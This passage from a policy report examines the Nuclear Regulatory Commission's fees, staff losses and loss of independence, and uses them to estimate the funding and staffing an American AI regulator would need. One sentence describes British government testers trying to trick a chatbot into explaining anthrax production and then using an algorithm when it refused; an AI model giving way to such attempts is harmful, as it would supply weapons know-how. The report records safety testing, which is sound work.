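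If the NRC exceeds a cap for any other reason, it must finish the review without charging the applicant or raising other licensees' fees. Taxpayers would presumably bear the cost. The agency calls this unlikely. Some commenters feared that staff would avoid work that might break a cap, and that applicants would drag out their dealings with the NRC. The NRC rejected both predictions and expected the caps to lead staff to identify important safety issues earlier.

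It is too early to know who is right about the caps. They should discourage aimless reviewing, but they also pressure reviewers to skip optional work, which often includes a second calculation by the agency's own analysts. A reviewer who wants one more check on an unfamiliar design will know how close the bill is to its cap. Paying overruns from public funds protects the applicant, but exceeding the cap would still embarrass the agency.

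### Who pays for rewriting the rules

The presidential order that led to the caps also required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. In the letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee published in September 2026, Senator Murray and Representative Kaptur counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, plus 71 guidance documents. They asked how many staff hours and dollars each rulemaking had used and would still need. They also asked how the cost would be split between service fees, annual fees and excluded activities, and how this would affect fees for medical and other materials licensees.

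Writing rules has no single customer, so the NRC would normally recover most of the cost through annual fees. Reactor owners would probably pay the largest share. But some of the changes, including new limits on radiation doses, also apply to hospitals and industrial users, which could have to help pay for an overhaul they did not request. The two members also asked which reviews and inspections the NRC had postponed or narrowed to make room for the work. With a fixed budget, delayed inspections may be a more serious problem than higher fees.

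### If a few AI developers paid

Reactor fees are fairly stable because the total is split among 95 reactors. If one closes and the budget stays the same, the fee for each of the others rises by about 1 percent. If five AI developers shared a regulator's costs equally and one left, the other four would each pay 25 percent more.

Very small groups of payers have already caused difficulties for the NRC. Only one company pays the annual fee for extracting uranium by pumping liquid through the ore. Its fee was $53,200 in 2024, $27,700 in 2025 and $50,300 in 2026. Only two of the 29 research reactors and similar facilities pay an annual fee. To keep fees stable, the NRC has moved some of both groups' costs to taxpayers. An AI regulator would probably have to do the same, or keep a reserve.

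An AI regulator would also have to decide how to divide its costs among developers. Equal shares work for reactors because they need roughly similar oversight, but would favour the largest AI developers. Shares based on revenue would be easier for smaller developers to afford, though one or two companies might then pay for most of the agency. The NRC uses a third method for fuel factories, which it scores by the regulatory effort their activities require. The two that handle highly enriched uranium pay $5.8 million each, and those making ordinary reactor fuel pay about $2 million each. This seems the fairest method for AI, but at first the regulator would not know which developers' work required the most oversight.

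New York has already decided to charge developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's AI safety law in March 2026, according to law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law, starting in January 2027. A developer that does not pay may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The law does not specify how to calculate the shares. Earlier versions of the bill had no such charge, and neither does California's similar law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

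Fees would be least suitable in a regulator's early years. A new AI agency would have to write rules, develop tests and train staff before it had much to bill for, and the few companies it charged would pay for a system that later entrants also used. Congress recognised this problem with advanced reactors when it excluded the cost of preparing to regulate them from fees until 2031, and public money would also be the simplest way to start an AI regulator.

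Developers could easily afford the fees later on, but the regulator should not depend on any one of them. If it kept the fees it collected and had five equal payers, it would lose a fifth of its income when one moved abroad, stopped training frontier models or refused to pay. A developer could threaten to do this in a dispute. An AI standards body funded directly by the industry would have the same weakness. Under the NRC's system, the Treasury would bear the loss and the regulator could keep working as long as Congress funded it. Multi-year appropriations would reduce the danger from government shutdowns without giving developers that power.

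## The loss of 500 staff between 2024 and 2026

The NRC lost staff even though its fee income was steady. Congress gave the agency enough money for 2,802 full-time equivalents (FTE) in fiscal 2026, but early that year it was using only about 2,380 FTE on an annual basis, more than 400 below the funded level. Experienced employees had left, and the agency had hired very few people to replace them.

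### How many people left

GAO attributed most of the NRC's net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026 to voluntary retirements. Commissioner Crowell testified in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and added only 59 (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). That is a net loss of 451 over a shorter period, which is broadly consistent with GAO's count.

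Nearly all of the net loss came after 19 January 2025, the day before President Trump returned to office, so GAO's starting date makes the decline look more gradual than it was. The agency had grown by about 200 people in the previous three years, from 2,686 in January 2022 to 2,885 on 19 January 2025, according to figures the NRC gave senators in August 2025. These figures exclude the Inspector General's office.

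The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) and its predecessors give the hiring and departures:

| Period | Hired | Left |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 117 | 290 |
| October to December 2025 | 7 | 116 |
| January to March 2026 | 10 | 173 |
| April to June 2026 | 55 | 68 |

The first row covers permanent employees only, while the others include temporary ones. Departures slowed in the spring of 2026. Hiring appeared to recover, but the NRC took on about 50 summer interns that quarter, and they may account for most of the 55 hires.

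Hiring fell by more than departures rose. The staff grew by 73 in 2024. If the historical average of about 8 percent of staff left that year, the NRC must have hired around 300 people. At those rates, it would have hired about 400 and lost about 300 in the 16 months that Crowell described. By this rough estimate, it actually hired about 340 fewer people than that and lost about 200 more.

### Which posts are empty

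Comparing each office's budget with the staff time it used shows where the NRC was shortest of people. The figures below come from the January-to-March edition of the *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), scaled up to a full year:

| Office | Budgeted FTE | Actual annual rate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector General | 68 | 43 | 37% |
| Security and incident response | 161 | 129 | 20% |
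| Research | 177 | 147 | 17% |
| General Counsel | 94 | 79 | 16% |
| Four regional offices | 672 | 587 | 13% |
| Nuclear materials | 313 | 274 | 13% |
| Reactor regulation | 522 | 468 | 10% |
| Whole agency, including offices not listed | 2,802 | 2,376 | 15% |

Some of these posts may have been vacant before 2025, so the table shows shortages rather than losses. The main reactor licensing office had a smaller shortfall than most, which fits the NRC's account of moving people to higher-priority work. The Inspector General's office, which investigates the NRC, had the largest shortfall in the table. Senator Edward Markey said the fiscal 2027 request would also cut that office's budget by 24 percent.

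The only detailed list of who left covers the 112 people who accepted the government's deferred resignation offer in 2025. The regional offices lost 35 of them, the reactor licensing office 24, the materials office 17 and the research office 10. Eight of the 112 were resident inspectors, including six senior residents from the Atlanta-based region. If the NRC still had about 150 residents, as it did in 2022, it lost roughly 5 percent of them this way, compared with 4 percent of its whole staff.

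The agency had to fill resident inspector posts because every operating plant must have at least two residents. Three of the 20 or so jobs it advertised between April and August 2025 were for senior resident inspectors. But new residents often come from the regional offices, which were already short of staff, so filling resident posts weakens those offices, as it did in the 1990s.

### Why people left and few replaced them

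#### Resignation offers and a hiring freeze

In early 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees paid leave if they agreed to resign or retire by 30 September, according to a GAO review of federal workforce changes. The NRC let all its employees apply and did not exclude anyone as essential. Those who accepted included the agency's general counsel and a specialist in safety culture. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, attributed about a third of the agency's staff losses in Trump's first year to the offers.

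Trump also froze federal hiring in January 2025. The freeze allowed exceptions for public safety, and the NRC hired 56 people between then and the end of July. But it hired only 12 permanent employees in the last six months of the fiscal year, while 175 left.

#### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, reorganise itself and decide on new reactors within 18 months. It also called for staff reductions, although the number of staff licensing new reactors could grow.

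The NRC told senators that it planned no compulsory layoffs and would rely on people leaving or changing jobs within the agency. But an order to cut staff must have made retirement more attractive to anyone already considering it. By November, however, Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer helping to carry out the order, was saying that the NRC was "almost certainly going to be growing", according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* (2025). By then the agency had already lost nearly 300 permanent employees in a single fiscal year.

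The reorganisation also left many employees unsure what their jobs would be from August 2025, when the NRC was considering a proposal, until the new structure took effect on 15 June 2026.

#### Competition from the industry

Ho Nieh, who became the NRC's chairman in January 2026, told the senators that departing employees had mentioned private-sector jobs, long commutes and companies that let people work from home full time. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse thought the agency was losing staff partly because of its own success, since faster licensing had helped revive the industry, which now wanted to hire the people who knew how licensing worked.

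Doug Robinson, the head of the reactor company Natura Resources, had seen Texas's oil and gas regulator repeatedly lose staff to the companies it regulated, which then complained that it was slow. An AI regulator would face the same problem, since anyone who learned to test frontier models there would be valuable to the developers.

Crowell was more worried about conditions inside the agency. He said the people leaving were the most senior and experienced, and those who remained risked burnout. He added that commissioners now had to think twice before speaking "for fear of being fired", and that this affected the staff too.

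The NRC already had difficulty recruiting before Trump's second term. GAO reported in 2023 that the agency struggled to hire and keep the people it needed to license advanced reactors, and recommended that it check whether its recruitment and retention incentives worked. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter sent to Nieh in June, lists that recommendation as still open. But the NRC was still growing until January 2025, so these problems cannot explain the sudden fall in staff.

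### The smaller budget request for 2027

The NRC asked for $892.3 million for fiscal 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing*. This is $79 million, or 8 percent, less than Congress provided for 2026. At the Senate hearing in May, the five commissioners defended the agency's work but disagreed about whether it would have enough staff.

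Nieh presented the cut as a result of greater efficiency. He attributed savings of about $6 million and 30 FTE to changes in licensing under the ADVANCE Act, and another $9 million and 40 FTE to changes in oversight, where the commissioners had just cut baseline inspection hours. Together these savings come to $15 million, less than a fifth of the cut. He also mentioned savings in corporate support. He said the NRC wanted to "do less with less" by dropping work that did not contribute to safety.

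Douglas Weaver agreed that the NRC could use fewer resources if it concentrated on what mattered most, but said it also needed to hire. It was looking for about 80 people, mainly from outside the agency. David Wright, chairman in 2025, saw a "silver lining" in the departures because less experienced employees could now take on more responsibility.

Crowell called the combination of fewer staff and more work "unsustainable". He argued that the NRC was meeting its faster schedules because it was handling new designs more or less one at a time, and that it might not keep up when several companies applied at once with different technologies. Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, warned that schedule pressure could start to drive decisions. In his experience, organisations made more mistakes when they had to hurry through complicated, connected tasks.

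Crowell's warning is the easiest to test because the NRC expects to review seven advanced reactor applications in fiscal 2027. The smaller budget would not necessarily force anyone out, since the agency already had far fewer staff than Congress had funded. But it would make some vacancies permanent before the NRC knew whether it needed to fill them.

### Hiring powers the NRC barely used

Congress had tried to make recruitment easier in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The act let the NRC hire some people directly, pay them more flexibly, and award bonuses for joining or for good performance. Direct hiring lets an agency appoint a qualified candidate without the usual federal competition, which can take months.

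By July 2026 the NRC had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people, an average of about $18,600 each. GAO found that the agency had not used the other two powers. The NRC told senators in August 2025 that it had made 27 direct hires since the previous October, but these presumably relied on other federal rules.

NRC officials told GAO that they wanted to finish the reorganisation and assess the workforce before using the powers more widely. For the assessment they were waiting for a new planning tool, which had been delayed several times and was due between October and December 2026. Two years is a long time to prepare when hundreds of people are leaving, even though it is sensible to work out which skills are scarce before paying extra for them. A supervisor who has just lost the only specialist in a subject can identify that gap without software. The NRC also had no measures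 for judging whether the powers worked, and GAO recommended that it develop some.

#### Pay at the NRC and at AI companies

The NRC's fee calculation for 2026 implies that an average reviewer or inspector costs about $228,000 a year in pay and benefits. Most of the technical jobs it advertised in 2025 were at grades 11 to 15 of its pay scale, which has a maximum of a little under $200,000. These salaries may be enough to attract an engineer who would otherwise work for an electricity company.

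They are much less attractive to an AI researcher. Advertised salaries for research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have commonly started at around $300,000, and company shares can be worth more than the salary. A bonus of $18,600 would do little to close that gap. Some people would accept lower pay for public service, or to see the work of several developers rather than one, but a regulator could not count on finding enough of them.

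#### What an AI agency would need in law

A new AI agency would therefore need the power to hire directly from its first day and its own pay scale. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which sets its own salaries, is a precedent. The agency probably still could not match AI developers' pay, but it could offer enough that a researcher with a family and a mortgage could afford to take the job.

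Fixed-term appointments would also help. A researcher might agree to spend three years at a regulator but not a whole career. The law would then have to address conflicts of interest, for example by requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies and to wait before working for a developer they had assessed. If these rules were too strict, few qualified people would apply.

Congress could also protect technical posts from general hiring freezes and resignation offers. The NRC's experience suggests adding a deadline for using the hiring powers, with regular public reports on vacancies, because permission to pay people more has little effect until managers decide whom to pay.

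### Was the NRC holding back nuclear power?

Executive Order 14300 was based on the belief that the NRC was too slow and had kept the United States from building reactors. Nieh agreed that the NRC was too slow. He said some reviews had taken too long and cost too much because the staff studied matters with little effect on safety. In one case, they spent time on a ventilation system that was near a reactor but was not safety equipment, until managers told them to stop.

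Recent reviews also suggest that earlier ones took longer than necessary. The NRC renewed the licence of the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in under 12 months. Senator Shelley Moore Capito said this was nearly half the time and cost of a typical renewal two years earlier. The agency approved construction of TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming in less than 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. The permit was the first for construction of a commercial reactor in nearly a decade.

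#### Faster reviews with fewer staff

The NRC began to improve before the staff left, so the improvement does not show that the agency works better with fewer people. TerraPower's chief executive said that the regulator had been a concern "four or five plus years ago" and that the company had seen progress even then. Whitehouse gave much of the credit to Congress, well-prepared applicants and the NRC's experienced staff.

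In October 2025 the agency also started setting targets for the hours and time spent on many routine reviews, and giving more attention to the riskiest parts. Software may have helped too, a view that *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) attributes to Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer.

The NRC's routine work gives a less encouraging picture. Operating plants regularly ask for amendments to their licences, for instance to change a test or use a different fuel. The NRC has been receiving these requests faster than it finishes them:

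| Licence amendments for operating reactors | Received | Completed | Pending at end | Completed on schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 98 | 111 | 192 | 94.6% |
| October to December 2025 | 100 | 41 | 256 | 90.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 145 | 124 | 278 | 60.5% |
| April to June 2026 | 113 | 79 | 310 | 93.5% |

The 43-day government shutdown in the autumn accounts for much of the drop in completions at the end of 2025. Most of the reviews that missed their schedules early in 2026 were only a few days late. But between April and June, with no shutdown, the NRC still completed 34 fewer amendment requests than it received. At that quarter's completion rate, it would need almost a year to clear the 310 pending requests, and its target for a single request is generally 12 months. It could therefore start missing the target even if each review required no more work than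 before.

These numbers suggest that the agency has less spare capacity than the fast reviews of Robinson and TerraPower imply. They do not prove that the staff losses caused the backlog, since companies also submitted more requests. They also do not measure the quality of the reviews, and a weakness that a hurried reviewer misses may go unnoticed for years.

#### Plants with licences that nobody built

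The claim that the NRC prevented new plants is weaker. Between 2012 and 2018 the agency issued combined licences to build and run 14 large reactors, but companies have completed only two of them. Those two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were finished years late and cost more than $30 billion. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, stopped construction in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Companies did not build the other ten.

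Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Camacho that cheap natural gas and a lack of financing were among the main reasons for the shortage of new plants. He described Trump's overhaul as an experiment to test the technology industry's theory that regulation was to blame.

Although some licences went unused, the NRC may still have discouraged construction. Its rules affect construction costs as well as licensing time, and investors may have avoided projects that never reached the application stage. As Nieh put it, "regulatory uncertainty is capital risk". The order was right that licensing could be quicker, but a faster NRC would probably not have saved most of the abandoned projects. Faster licensing may matter more for small reactors, if companies want to build many of the same design and cannot wait years for the first.

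An AI regulator would face the same complaint about slow reviews much sooner. An 18-month review is quick for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but a frontier AI model could be obsolete before a review that long was finished.

### Who controls the NRC's rules

The administration has also reduced the NRC's control over its own regulations. Under a February 2025 executive order, independent agencies must send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publishing them. If the office and the NRC cannot agree, the President decides. Commissioners used to vote publicly on proposed rules, but Nieh confirmed to Whitehouse that they no longer vote publicly before or after this review.

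Nieh said that the White House had mostly asked about the reasons for a rule and its costs and benefits, and had left the technical content largely intact. The public can still comment once the draft is published, but outsiders cannot check how much has changed without the original draft and the votes on it. The review also caused some of the delay that Trump's order was supposed to end. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion machines in May 2025, and Camacho reported the following February that it had been under White House review since July.

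A three-member steering committee manages the rewriting of the regulations. Its members are the NRC's executive director, the NRC's general counsel, and Cohen, from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. No commissioner attends its meetings. Whitehouse feared that the committee was acting as a "shadow commission". Nieh replied that it was a temporary arrangement for managing a large project, and that commissioners could reject its recommendations.

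Cohen had already been at the centre of a dispute over reactors that the Energy or Defense Department approves for its own use. Wright testified in September 2025 that Cohen had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" those approvals when the developers applied for commercial licences. Wright said he had objected. Someone familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Cohen had only proposed letting NRC staff take part in the departments' reviews so that those reviews and the NRC's could proceed together. The NRC adopted a version of that idea in January 2026. Stephen Burns, the former chairman, thought the idea was good but wanted to see whether the agency would still exercise its own judgement.

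All five commissioners promised the Senate that they would re-examine anything the departments had not investigated properly. It is less certain whether they could refuse a licence that the President wanted issued. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson after Hanson spoke out against cuts to the federal workforce, and three current officials told Camacho that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department. However, Crowell and Marzano have kept criticising the reforms in public and still have their jobs.

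The democratic argument for presidential control is that voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and an agency that answers to nobody can be slow or unreasonable for years. But Congress created the NRC to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion, and presidential control weakens that separation.

### Could an AI commission be independent?

Sunstein thinks it is "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress can still make an AI commission independent. He would let the commission investigate companies, require regular reports from them and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He is undecided on whether it should license models or charge AI companies for its costs, the two features that would make it most like the NRC.

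Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, is more pessimistic. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, he argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. He lists several proposals, including Senator Bernie Sanders's for a cabinet agency and Senator John Thune's for an office that could block a model's release. Under each, the President could dismiss the official in charge at will.

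Gadinis would prefer an independent body to write safety standards for AI developers and outside auditors to check that the developers followed them. His model is international accounting. The accounting profession set up a standards committee in 1973, but American securities regulators would not recognise the committee's rules until it became more independent. In 2001 a board replaced the committee, and its full-time members had to leave their firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

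This would protect the people who write the standards from dismissal by the President and let them start work without waiting for Congress. But accounting standards matter because governments make companies follow them. The accountants reformed their committee under pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which, on Gadinis's own reading of the law, now answers to the White House. If a developer ignored a private AI standard, someone with legal authority would still have to stop it from releasing the model. In the United States, that would probably be a federal official or a court.

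Auditors who depend on fees from the companies they audit have also failed before, most famously at Enron. A standards body would need the same scarce experts as a regulator. It might recruit them more easily because it could set its own salaries, but it would still need funding to pay them.

Congress could adopt part of Gadinis's idea while keeping the regulator a public agency. It could let the President appoint and dismiss the head of an AI regulator but require the technical staff to publish their assessment of a model, with secrets removed, before the White House reviewed the decision. The President could still overrule the staff, but the public would know if he did.

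## The American and British AI testing bodies compared in size with the nuclear regulator

CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, employs about 30 people. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff. The NRC has about 2,300 people, even after its recent staff losses. It also has legal powers that the two AI bodies lack. For example, neither of them can stop a company from releasing a model.

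### CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and focused it more on national security. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most figures are published under the name CAISI.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking and making biological or chemical weapons. CAISI also examines foreign models for backdoors. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and ignore the results.

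CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The loan ended with that fiscal year, which is probably why ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the budget at $10 million in November.

NIST describes CAISI's teams as small but gives no headcount. Two rough checks support the figure of about 30 that often appears online. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The second check uses the budget. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, then adds 10 percent for other overheads and a further 18 percent for contracts and computing. At those rates, $15 million pays for about 33 people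 and $10 million for only 22.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). The administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But a House bill to establish CAISI in law provided only $20 million, because a procedural rule barred the committee from exceeding the appropriators' ceiling.

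CAISI has problems with turnover as well as money. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials, a tenth of the office's staff of 30, would move to the White House.

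CAISI has also become less open. In a June letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. The most recent assessment on NIST's page covers GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Outsiders cannot tell how many American models CAISI has tested since June or what it found. The NRC, by contrast, publishes most of its inspection reports and safety evaluations, so critics can check its reasoning.

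CAISI's tests do not seem to have much influence on policy either. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had apparently tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers. The government can therefore stop a release, but officials could do so in this case without the technical finding that the law requires at the NRC.

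### Britain and the European Union

The British AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is also a research body with no regulatory powers. The institute says it has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. ABC News describes CAISI's $10 million as about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and Transformer puts that budget at almost six times CAISI's $15 million. These comparisons imply a budget of between $80 million and $90 million a year.

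That money has paid for tests of more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. The institute has also published a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says draws on two years of work in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. Some of the work is slow and manual. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in London trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to an algorithm they had built for the purpose.

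Developers respond to the British institute. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none from CAISI. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute has earned this influence by being useful, but a company in a hurry could still ignore it.

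The European Union's AI Office can enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information from them, test their models, and order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The European Commission, to which the office belongs, can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began to apply in August 2026. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but some of them fund research or promote the use of AI. Developers do not need the office's approval before releasing a model, so the office's position resembles that of the NRC when it challenges a plant that is already running.

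### The size of the gap

| | NRC | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2,300 | About 30 | Over 100 technical |
| Annual budget | $971.5 million | $10–15 million | $80–90 million |
| Can refuse permission to operate or release | Yes | No | No |

The NRC has at least 65 times CAISI's budget and about 11 times the British institute's. The comparison is a little unfair, because most NRC staff do work that neither AI body attempts, such as licensing and inspection. The NRC's research programme is a closer match, with 163 FTE and $66.1 million in fiscal 2026. The British institute is roughly that size and CAISI is much smaller, but neither country has an AI equivalent of the rest of the NRC.

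Britain also spends far more in proportion to its government's budget. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to devote the same share of its budget to AI testing, which is not far below the NRC's total cost. IFP asks for much less. It estimates that CAISI needs $84 million to do all the work set out for it in the administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. On IFP's cost assumptions, $84 million would support roughly 185 people.

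### Five developers at the NRC's ratios

Another way to estimate what an AI regulator needs is to divide the NRC by the things it regulates and apply the result to AI. The NRC oversees 94 operating reactors at 54 sites, and about 20 companies run them. Counting hospitals, factories and other users of radioactive materials, it has about 2,300 licensees. The table assumes five frontier developers:

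| NRC resources divided by | Staff for each | $ million for each | Staff for five | $ million for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All licensees | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 2 |
| Reactors | 24 | 10.3 | 122 | 52 |
| Reactor sites | 43 | 18.0 | 213 | 90 |
| Companies running reactors | 115 | 48.6 | 575 | 243 |
| Nothing (a whole NRC for AI) | – | – | 2,300 | 972 |

The answers range from five people to 2,300. Using only the $682.4 million that the NRC budgets for power reactors would lower the dollar figures for reactors, sites and companies by 30 percent, but the answers would still vary almost as widely.

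The first row, staff per licensee, is not a useful benchmark for AI because most NRC licensees are small users of radioactive material, such as hospitals with a few sources. These users need little attention and outnumber reactors by more than twenty to one, so the ratio mostly reflects the regulation of medicine and industry.

The figure per reactor is too low for a different reason. All 94 reactors share the same rules, research programme, lawyers and computer systems, so the NRC could not dismiss 24 people if one closed. An AI regulator would need its own rulebook and tests even if it oversaw only one developer, and it would have few companies to spread that work across.

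A site is a better equivalent for a developer, since it has one management and one security perimeter, and often more than one reactor. The figure per company compares the same kind of legal entity, but the average nuclear company runs almost five reactors, some hundreds of miles apart. These two rows suggest between 200 and 600 people. The lower figure is close to the number of staff IFP's $84 million would pay for, though IFP reached that sum by listing tasks, not by using the NRC as a benchmark.

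Treating each AI model as a reactor might be more natural. If five developers each released four important models a year, the NRC's ratios per reactor would give about 490 people and $207 million. But the NRC spreads its attention to a reactor over decades, while most of the work on a model has to happen around its release. Developers also decide how many models to release. A company that switched from four large releases a year to monthly updates would triple the apparent workload it creates for the regulator, even if each update changed little.

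#### What the companies could afford

The largest developers could afford the budget in even the most expensive row. If five of them shared the $818.8 million that the NRC recovers in fees, each would pay about $164 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day, which is more than the company's share for a whole year.

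Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Three months of the annual charge, $41 million, would have increased that loss by about 7 percent, which is noticeable but hardly ruinous. A smaller developer could find an equal share much harder to pay.

Reactor owners pay a larger share of their revenue than Anthropic would. American reactors generate roughly 780 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth about $35 billion, or $370 million per reactor. The annual NRC bill of $5.9 million is about 1.6 percent of a reactor's revenue, before any hourly charges. Anthropic's $164 million would be about 0.24 percent of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

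### An estimate from 2024

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine systems for auditing risky industries, mostly in the United States, to work out who should test advanced AI and how many people a public body would need. It concludes that public staff should carry out the most sensitive tests themselves, and that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of such staff.

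For each industry, they estimated how many public employees did auditing work and divided that number by the industry's revenue. They then multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the American AI industry's revenue at the time. The 1,800 auditing staff in aviation became 600 to 900 for AI, and the 1,200 in medical devices became 100 to 200. Nuclear cybersecurity gave the largest estimate, with 40 staff becoming 1,250 to 2,000.

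#### Where the nuclear figure comes from

The nuclear number depends on a very small market. The appendix puts aircraft sales at $63 billion and medical device sales at $185 billion. For nuclear power it uses spending on cybersecurity for American nuclear plants, which it puts at $0.36 billion, instead of electricity sales. That figure is a guess, made by dividing the world market for cybersecurity in the energy sector equally among several categories. The nuclear calculation therefore measures regulators against what plants spend on one kind of protection, rather than against what the industry sells, as the aviation calculation does.

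The staff figure is also uncertain. The appendix lists three groups of 12 people, and the main text rounds the total of 36 up to 40. Only one group works on cybersecurity. Another deals with fitness for duty, which includes testing plant workers for drugs and alcohol, and the third deals with the mock attacks that test a plant's guards. The groups are the same size because Stein and colleagues assumed that 108 employees divided their time equally among the listed duties.

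Thirty-six people divided by $0.36 billion is 100 people per billion dollars, but the appendix gives 66.67, which would fit 24 people. Scaled to a $25 billion industry, the ratio for the 12 cybersecurity staff would give about 830 people, and the ratio for all 36 would give 2,500. Dividing the 36 by the $35 billion of electricity sales instead would give only about 26 people for a $25 billion industry.

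A fairer comparison also gives a figure within the published range of 1,250 to 2,000 people. The whole NRC has about 66 employees for every billion dollars of nuclear electricity, almost exactly the ratio in the appendix. At that ratio, a $25 billion AI industry would have a regulator of about 1,640 people. The agreement is a coincidence, and this comparison uses an entire regulator in place of a small cybersecurity team. The range is therefore reasonable for an AI regulator on the scale of the NRC, but not for the team that would test models.

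Stein and colleagues called their capacity figures "initial, rough approximations" and noted that the size of the AI industry does not necessarily match the demand for audits. They recommended hundreds of staff, fewer than the 2,000 they derived from the nuclear industry. Quoting only the 2,000 omits both the caveats and the other industries they considered.

#### The same method at 2026 revenues

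The method gives strange results once AI companies grow quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. Multiplying each quarter by four gives annual rates of $5.6 billion and $68 billion, and so these staff numbers for overseeing Anthropic alone:

| Model industry | Staff per $ billion | At the 2025 rate | At the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
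| Nuclear cybersecurity | 66.67 | 373 | 4,534 |
| Aviation | 28.92 | 162 | 1,967 |
| Medical devices | 6.54 | 37 | 445 |

By this method, a regulator would have had to grow twelvefold in a year to keep up with one company. At the nuclear ratio, it would now need nearly twice as many people as the NRC to cover that company, not counting OpenAI or Google. Some of the extra revenue reflects more capable models, which may need more testing. But much of it comes from more customers using the same models, and testing a model's ability to design a weapon takes the same effort whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million.

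#### Counting the work on each model

A second, less quoted estimate in the same appendix avoids this problem. Stein and colleagues asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work it would take to audit one model. The specialists estimated that, one to three years ahead and if the risks proved serious, each of the four largest tasks would take 10 to 100 people for a month. These tasks were testing by experts in particular dangers, tests of what the model might do on its own, studies of how people use it, and studies of its wider effects. Judging the evidence would take another 3 to 20 people, and managing the project 2 to 5.

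These add up to between 45 and 425 months of one person's work per model. For 20 models a year, a regulator would need between 75 and about 710 people, not counting smaller tasks such as checking the company's security. The number of people needed depends on the amount of testing, not on sales.

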